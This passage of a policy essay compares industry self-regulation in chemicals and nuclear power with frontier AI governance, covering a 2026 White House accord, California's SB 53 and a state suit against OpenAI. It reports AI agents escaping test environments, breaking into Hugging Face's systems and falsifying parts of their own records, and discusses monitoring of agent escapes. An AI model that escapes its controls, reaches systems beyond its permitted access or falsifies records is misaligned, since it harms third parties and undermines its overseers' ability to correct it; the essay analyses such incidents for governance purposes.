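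Finally, the institute could turn to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". When King and Lenox wrote, the institute had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the commission, which could then carry out its own inspection. In one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The institute rarely had to involve the commission, but operators knew that it could.

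The nuclear case lacks a comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every firm tends to join such a programme at the same time, so researchers struggle to identify its effect. Nuclear safety might have improved anyway as the commission tightened its rules and operators gained experience. Rees's account shows how peer oversight worked, but it can't show how safe the plants would have been without it.

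### Which of these conditions frontier AI meets

Five conditions recur in these cases, though no study tested them separately:

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2005 | ISO 14001 | Nuclear institute | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcomes | Toxic emissions and accidents | Time in breach of the law | Few serious accidents to count | Mainly incidents that companies disclose |
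| Sanctions | No expulsions | Few under the standard, but regulators could fine plants | The regulator could close a plant | Few, and companies can rewrite their own rules |
| Outside checks | None required | Usually an outside auditor | The institute and the regulator | Mostly by invitation |
| Threat of law | Present, but weak for some pollutants | Strong | Strong | Varies by country |
| Common fate | Strong after Bhopal | Weak, since members come from many industries | Very strong | Strong for a major disaster, weaker otherwise |

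Frontier developers come closest to meeting the last condition. A catastrophe involving one company's model would probably bring strict rules for all of them. But companies with a common fate can protect themselves either by making the industry safer or by persuading people that it already is. King and Lenox point out that a fishing community that overfishes goes hungry whatever the public thinks, while a trade association can protect its members by changing public opinion alone.

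Companies also have an incentive to free-ride on their rivals' efforts. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that the whole industry often bears the cost when self-regulation fails, so a company can save money by doing less and hoping that its rivals do enough. *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care for the Criminology Research Council, concludes that most firms' voluntary compliance may ultimately depend on forcing the minority of free riders to comply.

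AI companies may struggle to enforce shared standards on one another. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. A company that left an industry association could also carry on training and selling its models. Someone outside the industry therefore needs the power to impose a penalty. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article on the Tuck School of Business website, King writes that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. In late 2025 the United States had no federal law on large language models, so American developers had no close equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to back up self-regulation.

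Outside checks are improving, as METR's access to Anthropic shows. Experience with Responsible Care suggests that these checks should measure harm or near misses directly, as well as examine the management system. For example, an auditor could record how many agents escaped their test environments, how long each was loose and whether it reached anyone else's computers.

Such counts would need common definitions and a common unit, such as incidents per million agent runs. Otherwise the company that ran the most tests would look the most dangerous. King and Lenox similarly worried that members of Responsible Care might have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. Outside checks on how thoroughly each company searches its records would reduce this bias.

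### Where the comparison breaks down

Even good measurements of minor incidents may be of little use for estimating the risk of catastrophes. Suppose the chance of a disaster each year is 2% under one process and 1% under a better one. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then about 82% under the first process and 90% under the second. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be almost no evidence of which process the industry used, even though the first is twice as dangerous.

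The effect of self-regulation is even harder to measure in frontier AI because there are so few developers. The study of Responsible Care's effect on accidents had 23,780 observations, each covering one plant for one year, and still could not estimate the size of the effect precisely. Six AI companies would provide only six yearly observations each year.

An industry with few companies also has advantages. The companies can watch one another more closely, and a large developer may gain so much from the industry's good reputation that it will pay more than its share to protect it. King and Lenox make this argument about Du Pont and the chemical industry. But one careless developer outside the programme could still cause a catastrophe.

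AI also changes much faster than these industries did. Responsible Care began in 1989, King and Lenox published their test of it in 2000, and studies of compulsory certification appeared more than a decade after it started. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model and, within four weeks, cancelled the launch of its successor. By the time a ten-year study was finished, companies would probably have abandoned the process it evaluated, and the models it covered would probably be out of use.

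Companies could get some answers sooner by experimenting on their own processes. A laboratory could test a new monitoring rule by introducing it in a random half of its test environments, planting the same number of escape attempts in each half and comparing how many its staff caught. It could do this in weeks, and an outside evaluator could choose the environments and count the results. The experiment would not show how well the rule works against a more capable model that tries to hide what it is doing, so the laboratory would have to repeat it with each new generation of models.

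## Using company process in place of law

In September 2026 the White House asked frontier AI developers to police themselves without a regulator behind them. American nuclear operators policed one another, but they had a regulator that could shut down a plant. The White House accord is the fullest attempt so far to use company process where other dangerous industries have law, though its first deadlines are not until the end of December.

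### The four commitments

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the company signatories: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). (xAI is now part of SpaceX, so later statements name SpaceX instead.)

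Each company promised to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Each company also promised that an internal team would check that the controls work and that any faults are fixed, and that an independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess whether the controls work. An independent board committee would oversee all this and receive reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

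NPR noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. But the fourth commitment improves on the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, none of which assigns internal auditors to check compliance and report to the board.

The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Zuckerberg likewise told reporters that the accord was a start, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

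The September text had no dates. The companies agreed some on 3 December, when they met the White House's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that followed:

| Commitment | What the companies agreed in December | What each company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | What the standards require |
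| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Its size and powers |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who it is, what it examines and when it finishes |
| Board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | What it does about any faults |

LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, which fits the facts better, since the companies promised only to "aim" for the date of the board meeting.

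### What the accord leaves out

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump suggested that about ten people might oversee it. The task force can ask the companies whether they met the December dates it set, but neither the task force nor the accord has a published list of penalties.

The accord also lacks audit criteria. The auditor has to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning excluded the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so an auditor could have found that the monitoring was operating as intended.

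The words "during training and deployment" leave a similar gap, because those agents were taking part in a test, and a company could say that a test is neither training nor deployment. The accord's promise that models will not hack other systems does cover the break-in, but it sets an outcome without specifying what a company must do to achieve it.

Stan points out that the companies also did not agree on a date for finishing the audits. The reported text does not require them to publish the auditors' findings, and the roadmap is the only item they promised to announce.

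Suppose a signatory hires an auditor on 30 December to examine only the filter that stops its chatbot from answering questions about chemical weapons. In January it writes a two-page standard for its controls, and on 29 January its board committee meets for an hour. The company has met every deadline, but nobody from outside has examined the environments where it tests its agents. Another signatory might give its auditor access to all its systems, yet both companies could issue the same press release.

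Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly complains that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. She points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so a firm could audit controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who can do them, but her description of the text is accurate.

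The companies could fix some of this without new law. When a company names its auditor, it could publish the terms of the engagement: the systems the auditor will examine, the criteria, the date of the opinion and any other business between the two firms. This would fit on a page or two and reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The second set of promises came from Britain. King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and confidential talks continued through the autumn, run by the Ditchley Foundation, which works on relations between Britain and the United States. The foundation published the result on 4 December in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

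Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists ten principles, including "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design". Few people would object to either, and it is hard to think of a product launch that either would clearly forbid.

The notes on how to apply the principles are more useful. Under the principle on accountability, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most serious decisions about health, justice, education or security. A company could turn that into a process with a named office and a deadline for replies, and an outsider could test it by lodging an appeal.

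It is unclear what each company has promised. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement describes people from those companies and Amazon as contributors to the principles, but includes no list of signatories. It quotes George Osborne of OpenAI as saying that the company welcomes the principles, which is a weaker commitment than signing them.

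The Ditchley Foundation writes that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system, so it would be unfair to judge the principles as a failed attempt at one. Thesis9 notes that nobody checks whether companies follow the principles, but suggests that campaigners, journalists and politicians can cite them against a company that falls short. This may have some effect on firms that sell to the public, but only if someone notices the breach, and campaigners cannot see most of what frontier developers do in their laboratories.

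Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks show companies cannot go on acting as if they alone decide what happens. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, is separately using the country's coming G20 presidency to seek international guardrails, which is a more likely route to binding rules.

### An industry standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a US-led standards body for AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. By mid-September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht summarises. The accord had signatures and dates by early December, and the principles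 had a published text, but the standards body was still under discussion when last reported on in September.

A shared body is potentially the strongest of the three, because it could use the same tests and pass mark for every developer. A company could no longer choose a friendly auditor or a convenient scope. Musk suggested a variation in September, in which leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones would test each other's models. Rivals have the expertise, but each would have a commercial reason to fail a competitor's model, or to go easy on it in return for the same treatment.

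A voluntary version of FINRA for AI would also lack its legal authority. Federal law requires most firms that trade securities with the American public to belong to FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. FINRA can fine its members or expel them, and for most, expulsion would mean closing the business. An AI company that disliked its test results could leave a voluntary body and release the model anyway.

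Hassabis's idea is an odd example of replacing law with self-regulation, because a faithful copy of FINRA would need a statute. Without one, the industry would have a shared testing laboratory, which would still be useful because it could develop tests that a later law might require.

### The case for relying on companies

Marchant defended soft law only as a second-best option, but some supporters of the accord are more positive. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NPR that the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including in making models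 safer.

Speed is the most obvious advantage. The companies agreed on dates just over two months after signing the accord, and the last of those dates is four months after the signing. The EU took about three years to pass its AI Act. But so far the companies have been quick only to make promises, and they can also abandon a promise quickly, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did. A law is slow to pass partly because many people have to agree to it, and for the same reason one company can't repeal it when it is under pressure.

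Supporters also argue that only the companies understand their models. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex systems. The argument has some merit, since governments pay less than AI laboratories and have struggled to hire people who can evaluate frontier models. But the outside investigators who went into OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in learned a good deal in six days. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier models.

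Companies' expertise is a reason to let them help write the rules, but it doesn't follow that they should also decide whether they have complied. Microsoft, which has plenty of technical expertise, reaches a similar conclusion in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026). It proposes that governments build on the standards and practices already emerging in industry while retaining authority over the requirements.

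Company process can also reach further than law. A government's authority is mostly limited to its own territory, whereas Marchant observed that a voluntary guideline can apply in every country. A company can follow one set of internal rules in all its offices. Cooperation has to involve companies as well as states, because no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, as a group of governments declared in November 2026 (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

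Still, a pledge applies only to those who sign it. All six signatories of the accord are American, and China's DeepSeek, France's Mistral, Microsoft and Amazon have not signed. A law can apply to any company that wants to sell in the jurisdiction that passed it, wherever the company is based, so a statute in a large market such as the EU or the United States may well cover more of the relevant developers than a pledge does.

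The best argument for waiting is that an early law may lock in the wrong rule. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in a congressional AI task force's report. A statute that required a particular test of hacking ability could easily become obsolete too, since OpenAI had to build a new test for GPT-6 Astra.

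But this argument is much weaker against the accord's own four steps, which are among the rules least likely to prove wrong once they are in law. Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee would have been sensible advice for a chemical company in 1990, and will probably still be sensible for an AI developer in 2036. The tests, thresholds and audit criteria go out of date quickly, but a legislature could require the four steps and leave those details to an agency or a standards body that can revise them every few months.

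### The case against

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers could reduce AI's risks and harms to Americans. In his view, competition drives companies to make unsafe decisions, and the public bears the consequences.

There is evidence of that pressure at OpenAI. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that staff concerns about model security had gone unheeded months before the Hugging Face break-in. Duball writes that, according to company emails the newspaper saw, executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

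Commercial pressure evidently does not always win. The day before the signing, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to sell within weeks. Critics worry that the outcome depends on who makes the decision. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told NPR that it was crucial to make sure the leading laboratories' intentions matched the public interest, and warned that the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improved.

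The accord's vagueness makes that pressure harder to resist. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that it leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December dates address only a small part of this objection. A safety manager who wants to delay a launch can now point to a deadline for having minimum standards, but the company decides how low the minimum is. Vagueness is the easiest fault to fix voluntarily, since the six companies could agree on common standards next month if they wanted to.

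Free riding is harder to solve by agreement. Suppose better monitoring costs each of the six signatories $100 million a year. A disaster at any of them would bring lawsuits and lost customers for all of them, so each company that adopts the monitoring cuts every signatory's expected losses by $30 million. These figures are invented, but they show the problem:

- If all six adopt it, each gains 6 × $30 million and pays $100 million, so it is $80 million better off.
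- If one company drops out while the other five carry on, it gains 5 × $30 million and pays nothing, so it is $150 million better off.
- If all six reason this way, nobody adopts it and nobody gains anything.

Dropping out is worth $70 million to each company whatever the others do, so a penalty larger than that would make it cheaper to stay in. Lost business would work as well as a fine. If customers took $80 million of business away from any company that neglected its monitoring, no government would need to be involved. But customers can only do this if they know which companies neglect their monitoring, so the missing duty to publish matters almost as much as the missing penalties.

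Frontier developers have less reason than nuclear operators to expect federal intervention. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised to "never stifle" the technology. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. AI executives and investors were also among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The donations do not prove that donors influenced policy, but the evidence as a whole suggests that a federal penalty was not close.

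### Does soft law delay hard law or prepare the way for it?

Critics often suspect that companies make pledges to delay legislation. Supporters reply that legislators can copy pledges that have already been tested. Both have happened, sometimes in the same industry.

In 1998 the US Federal Trade Commission told Congress that the internet industry's own codes were failing to protect children's personal data. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act within months. The act kept a role for self-regulation by letting industry groups submit their own guidelines to the commission for approval.

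The commission treated adults' data differently. In 1999 it advised Congress to hold off on a general privacy law and give self-regulation more time. A year later it found that too few websites were following basic privacy practices and asked for a law. A new president then appointed a new chairman, who withdrew the request in 2001. More than twenty years later, Congress had still not passed a general privacy law.

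Nobody can know whether Congress would have acted in 1999 if the commission had asked it to. But by the time the evidence against self-regulation was available, the officials who would have acted on it were about to leave office. Waiting for evidence can delay legislation until the political chance to pass it is gone.

Elsewhere soft law has led fairly directly to hard law. The Declaration of Helsinki called for independent review of medical research, and many governments later required it. In AI, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework, which several already did voluntarily. Outside evaluation may also become a legal requirement. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. OpenAI backed the bill in September, according to a Politico report that Rubio-Licht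 cites, and Anthropic has since voluntarily given evaluators from METR access comparable to an employee's.

Several companies are now asking for legislation, which counts against the theory that they make pledges only to avoid it. Microsoft wants mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. LaCasse reports that Anthropic and OpenAI recently published their own views on how AI should be regulated, and that Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates has asked Congress to create a separate AI regulator. A company may support a law because it already complies and its smaller rivals do not. The details of such proposals therefore deserve careful reading, though a self-interested proposal can still be a good one.

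There is little sign so far that the accord has delayed a federal law. Congress was already at an impasse before the companies signed, and Trump already opposed legislation. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap, which seems right for the autumn of 2026. That view will face a harder test from January, when Democrats take control of a new Congress and the companies' minimum standards and first board meetings are due. Opponents of a bill will be able to argue that the accord has only just begun and deserves time to work, as the Federal Trade Commission said of privacy codes in 1999.

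Public concern may also fall after the companies announce their auditors. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. If those figures fall, legislators will feel less pressure, even though hiring an auditor is not evidence that anything is safer.

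The task force could make the accord more useful to legislators than the privacy codes were. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October and has until about mid-February, 120 days, to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. It has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects in AI risk, including model control and accountability. By its February deadline, the task force should be able to see each company's minimum standards and the terms on which each hired its auditor.

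The signatories' remark about codifying the steps is weak because the phrase "over time" commits nobody to a decision. A date and a condition would be better. For instance, the six companies could agree that if any of them has not published an audit opinion by the end of June 2027, all of them will support a bill that makes the four steps compulsory. Companies that mean to keep their promises would lose little by agreeing, and they would have a reason to press a slow signatory to finish, since one company's delay would commit all six to supporting the bill.

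## Backing company process with law

A bill that made the accord's four steps compulsory would give company process the full force of law. Weaker kinds of legal backing already exist, and several need no new statute. For example, a court can hold a company to what it told the public, and a customer can write a voluntary standard into a contract.

### Broken promises as deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Roughly, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company that publishes a safety policy and then ignores it may have deceived its customers, even if it had no duty to publish one.

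In the best-known example, the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2012 Facebook accepted an order to stop. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had violated that order. The first case brought no fine because the FTC usually needs an order in place before it can penalise a company for deception.

The FTC has used the same power against smaller AI companies. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision of claiming without good evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. That case was about a product's performance, and the FTC does not appear to have brought a case against a frontier developer for breaking its own safety framework.

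Such a case would be harder to win. Few people who pay for a chatbot have read the developer's rules for testing agents, so the FTC might struggle to show that those rules affected anyone's choice.

### California's suit against OpenAI

States have their own consumer protection laws, and California has now used its laws against a frontier developer. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both of which long predate frontier AI.

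Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If a court agrees, policies that OpenAI adopted voluntarily will have legal consequences.

Part of the dispute is about what OpenAI disclosed. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had made only 27 public. The other incidents may have been minor, and OpenAI may never have promised to publish them all, so the gap does not prove deception. It would look much worse if OpenAI had implied the public list was complete.

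OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. It is fair to ask why Bonta has sued only OpenAI, but the same technical problem at rival companies would not excuse a company for misleading people.

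A developer that had promised nothing could still be liable under the nuisance claim, because a public nuisance is an interference with rights that a whole community shares. California counties used this law against former makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019. Courts elsewhere have been less willing to apply it so broadly. Oklahoma's supreme court, for example, rejected a nuisance claim over opioids in 2021.

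Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on what counts as one violation. If each misleading statement counts as one, the penalty could be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge counted well over 200,000 violations at $1,250 each.

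A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money, because OpenAI could not rewrite the order as it can its own framework. The suit also gives the state a way to demand evidence. Bonta complains that OpenAI has so far answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

Bonta already had a binding agreement with OpenAI, signed when the company restructured in 2025, that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement made a voluntary part of the company's governance enforceable without a new law. But an attorney general has the chance to obtain such an agreement only when a company needs official approval for something.

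Other state suits concern harm to users. Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies was the first by a state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Boone reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous advice.

### Standards as evidence of due care

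Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A voluntary standard can help a court decide what reasonable care was. In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2002), a girl had broken her leg on playground equipment, and the trial judge kept the jury from hearing about national playground safety guidelines. South Carolina's supreme court held that the jury should have heard about them, even though the law did not require the school district to follow them.

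Following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T. J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The court still found the owners of the two tugs at fault, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting new and available devices.

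Both cases could matter a good deal for AI. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and destroys a hospital's records. The hospital could show the jury the October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, which advise developers to limit agents' network access to approved destinations. If the developer had no such limit, it would have to explain why. It could reply that no other laboratory had one either, but the tug owners made much the same argument and lost.

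The hospital could also point to the developer's own framework. Courts often admit a company's internal rules as evidence but hesitate to treat them as the legal standard, because that would punish companies for setting stricter rules for themselves than the law requires. No court appears to have decided yet whether a frontier safety framework or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a developer took due care.

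### Buyers, insurers, funders and journals

Organisations that a company depends on can also make a voluntary process a condition of doing business:

| Who sets the condition | A real case | Frontier AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle claims that it misled US agencies about meeting the cybersecurity terms of its contracts | No known case about a developer's safety process |
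| Insurer | Travelers sued in 2022 to cancel a cyber policy, saying the customer had overstated its login security, and the customer agreed to the cancellation | Some insurers exclude generative AI, but none is known to have enforced a safety process |
| Funder | In 2001 US officials suspended federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University after a volunteer died | Stanford holds back grants until its ethics review is complete, but large developers pay for their own research |
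| Journal | From 2005 leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not publicly registered in advance | Conferences can reject papers, but developers can publish on their own websites |

The journals' rule on trial registration worked quickly. Registrations on the main US register rose by about 73% between May and October 2005, and two years later Congress made registration compulsory for many trials. Researchers complied because their careers depended on those journals, but frontier developers do not depend on any journal in that way.

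Large customers probably have the most influence over AI developers. A bank could refuse to buy access to a model until it had read an outside auditor's full opinion. It could also require the developer by contract to follow its own published framework, which would give the bank a claim for breach if the developer didn't. An insurer that excludes AI from its coverage, by contrast, gives a developer no reason to improve.

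### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, goes further by making a published framework compulsory. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

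A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The framework must explain how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. The act does not set the thresholds or require outside assessment, so a company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

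If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A developer could still abandon a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February, but it would have to do so publicly.

A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This is one of the few rules anywhere that covers unreleased models.

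The act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state therefore does not have to argue over whether any customer had read the framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

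The act protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish or silence them if they report a serious danger, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. An ordinary engineer may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead. This part of the act does not protect a safety researcher who reports a problem to an outside evaluator, because outside evaluators are not among the listed recipients.

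### The first year

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The break-in at Hugging Face was the obvious first test. This is how it compares with the four kinds of incident that SB 53 covers:

| Reportable incident | The July 2026 break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone tampers with or steals model weights, causing death or injury | No reported death or injury |
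| A catastrophic risk results in harm | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last kind of incident excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test measured hacking rather than deception, and Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records, so someone could argue that the incident qualified. But the state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

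Legislators had narrowed the definition before they passed the bill. A California State Assembly analysis lists late changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some kinds of incident to those that result in actual harm. The narrower definition spares officials a flood of trivial reports, but it also leaves out the near misses from which they would learn most about how controls fail. A near miss can be serious, as when control of hundreds of agents is lost for two and a half days.

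OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway and has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In an August 2025 letter to the state, OpenAI had sought lighter rules, suggesting that California treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (OpenAI, 2025).

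California's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the state's definitions, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The Office of Emergency Services starts publishing anonymised annual reports on incidents that same year. If the threshold doesn't change, those reports may contain very little.

The duty to follow one's own framework has also been tested. In May 2026 OpenAI published a "Frontier Governance Framework" to comply with SB 53. OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning tiers to any of them. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul commitments,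 alleges at least three violations.

OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and says the newer document explains how those practices meet regulatory requirements. That defence is reasonable for the categories both documents cover, but weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess.

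Whatever a court decides, the Midas Project, an outside group, found the problem just by comparing OpenAI's promise with its published reports. SB 53 lets the group point to a possible violation of the law, whereas under a voluntary framework it could only have complained. However, three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

The law may also lead companies to promise less. OpenAI could have avoided the allegation by never mentioning tiers. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) defends SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy while companies design their own risk management. She also argues that California needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. A minimum standard for frameworks would also help by limiting how far companies could weaken their promises to make them easier to keep.

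### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, and the act creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect in January 2027, so there is no enforcement record yet.

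Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires large developers to have frameworks and yearly independent audits (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). According to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), no other US jurisdiction requires such audits. Dunne regards the three laws as a coordinated set, with California supplying transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit.

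An audit addresses SB 53's dependence on what companies choose to publish, provided the framework is specific enough to check.

Companies may follow the strictest of these laws everywhere rather than run a different process for each state. KPMG suggests that the strictest laws could become a de facto national standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to publish safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

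The main threat to these laws is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a limit on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that threatens to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Dunne says this one helped to narrow or roll back laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the White House followed the order in March 2026 with a framework for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard that would pre-empt state rules. By then two attempts at pre-emption in Congress had failed.

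In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft of the "Great American AI Act", which would pre-empt state law but keep much of its content. It would require developers to report on their safeguards and incidents to a federal centre, which would license independent organisations to audit them.

That trade could be worthwhile, since one strong national audit rule would reach more developers than three state laws. But a federal law that removed state duties and put little in their place would be a loss, particularly now that it is becoming clear where the state laws need fixing. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

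### The European code and standards

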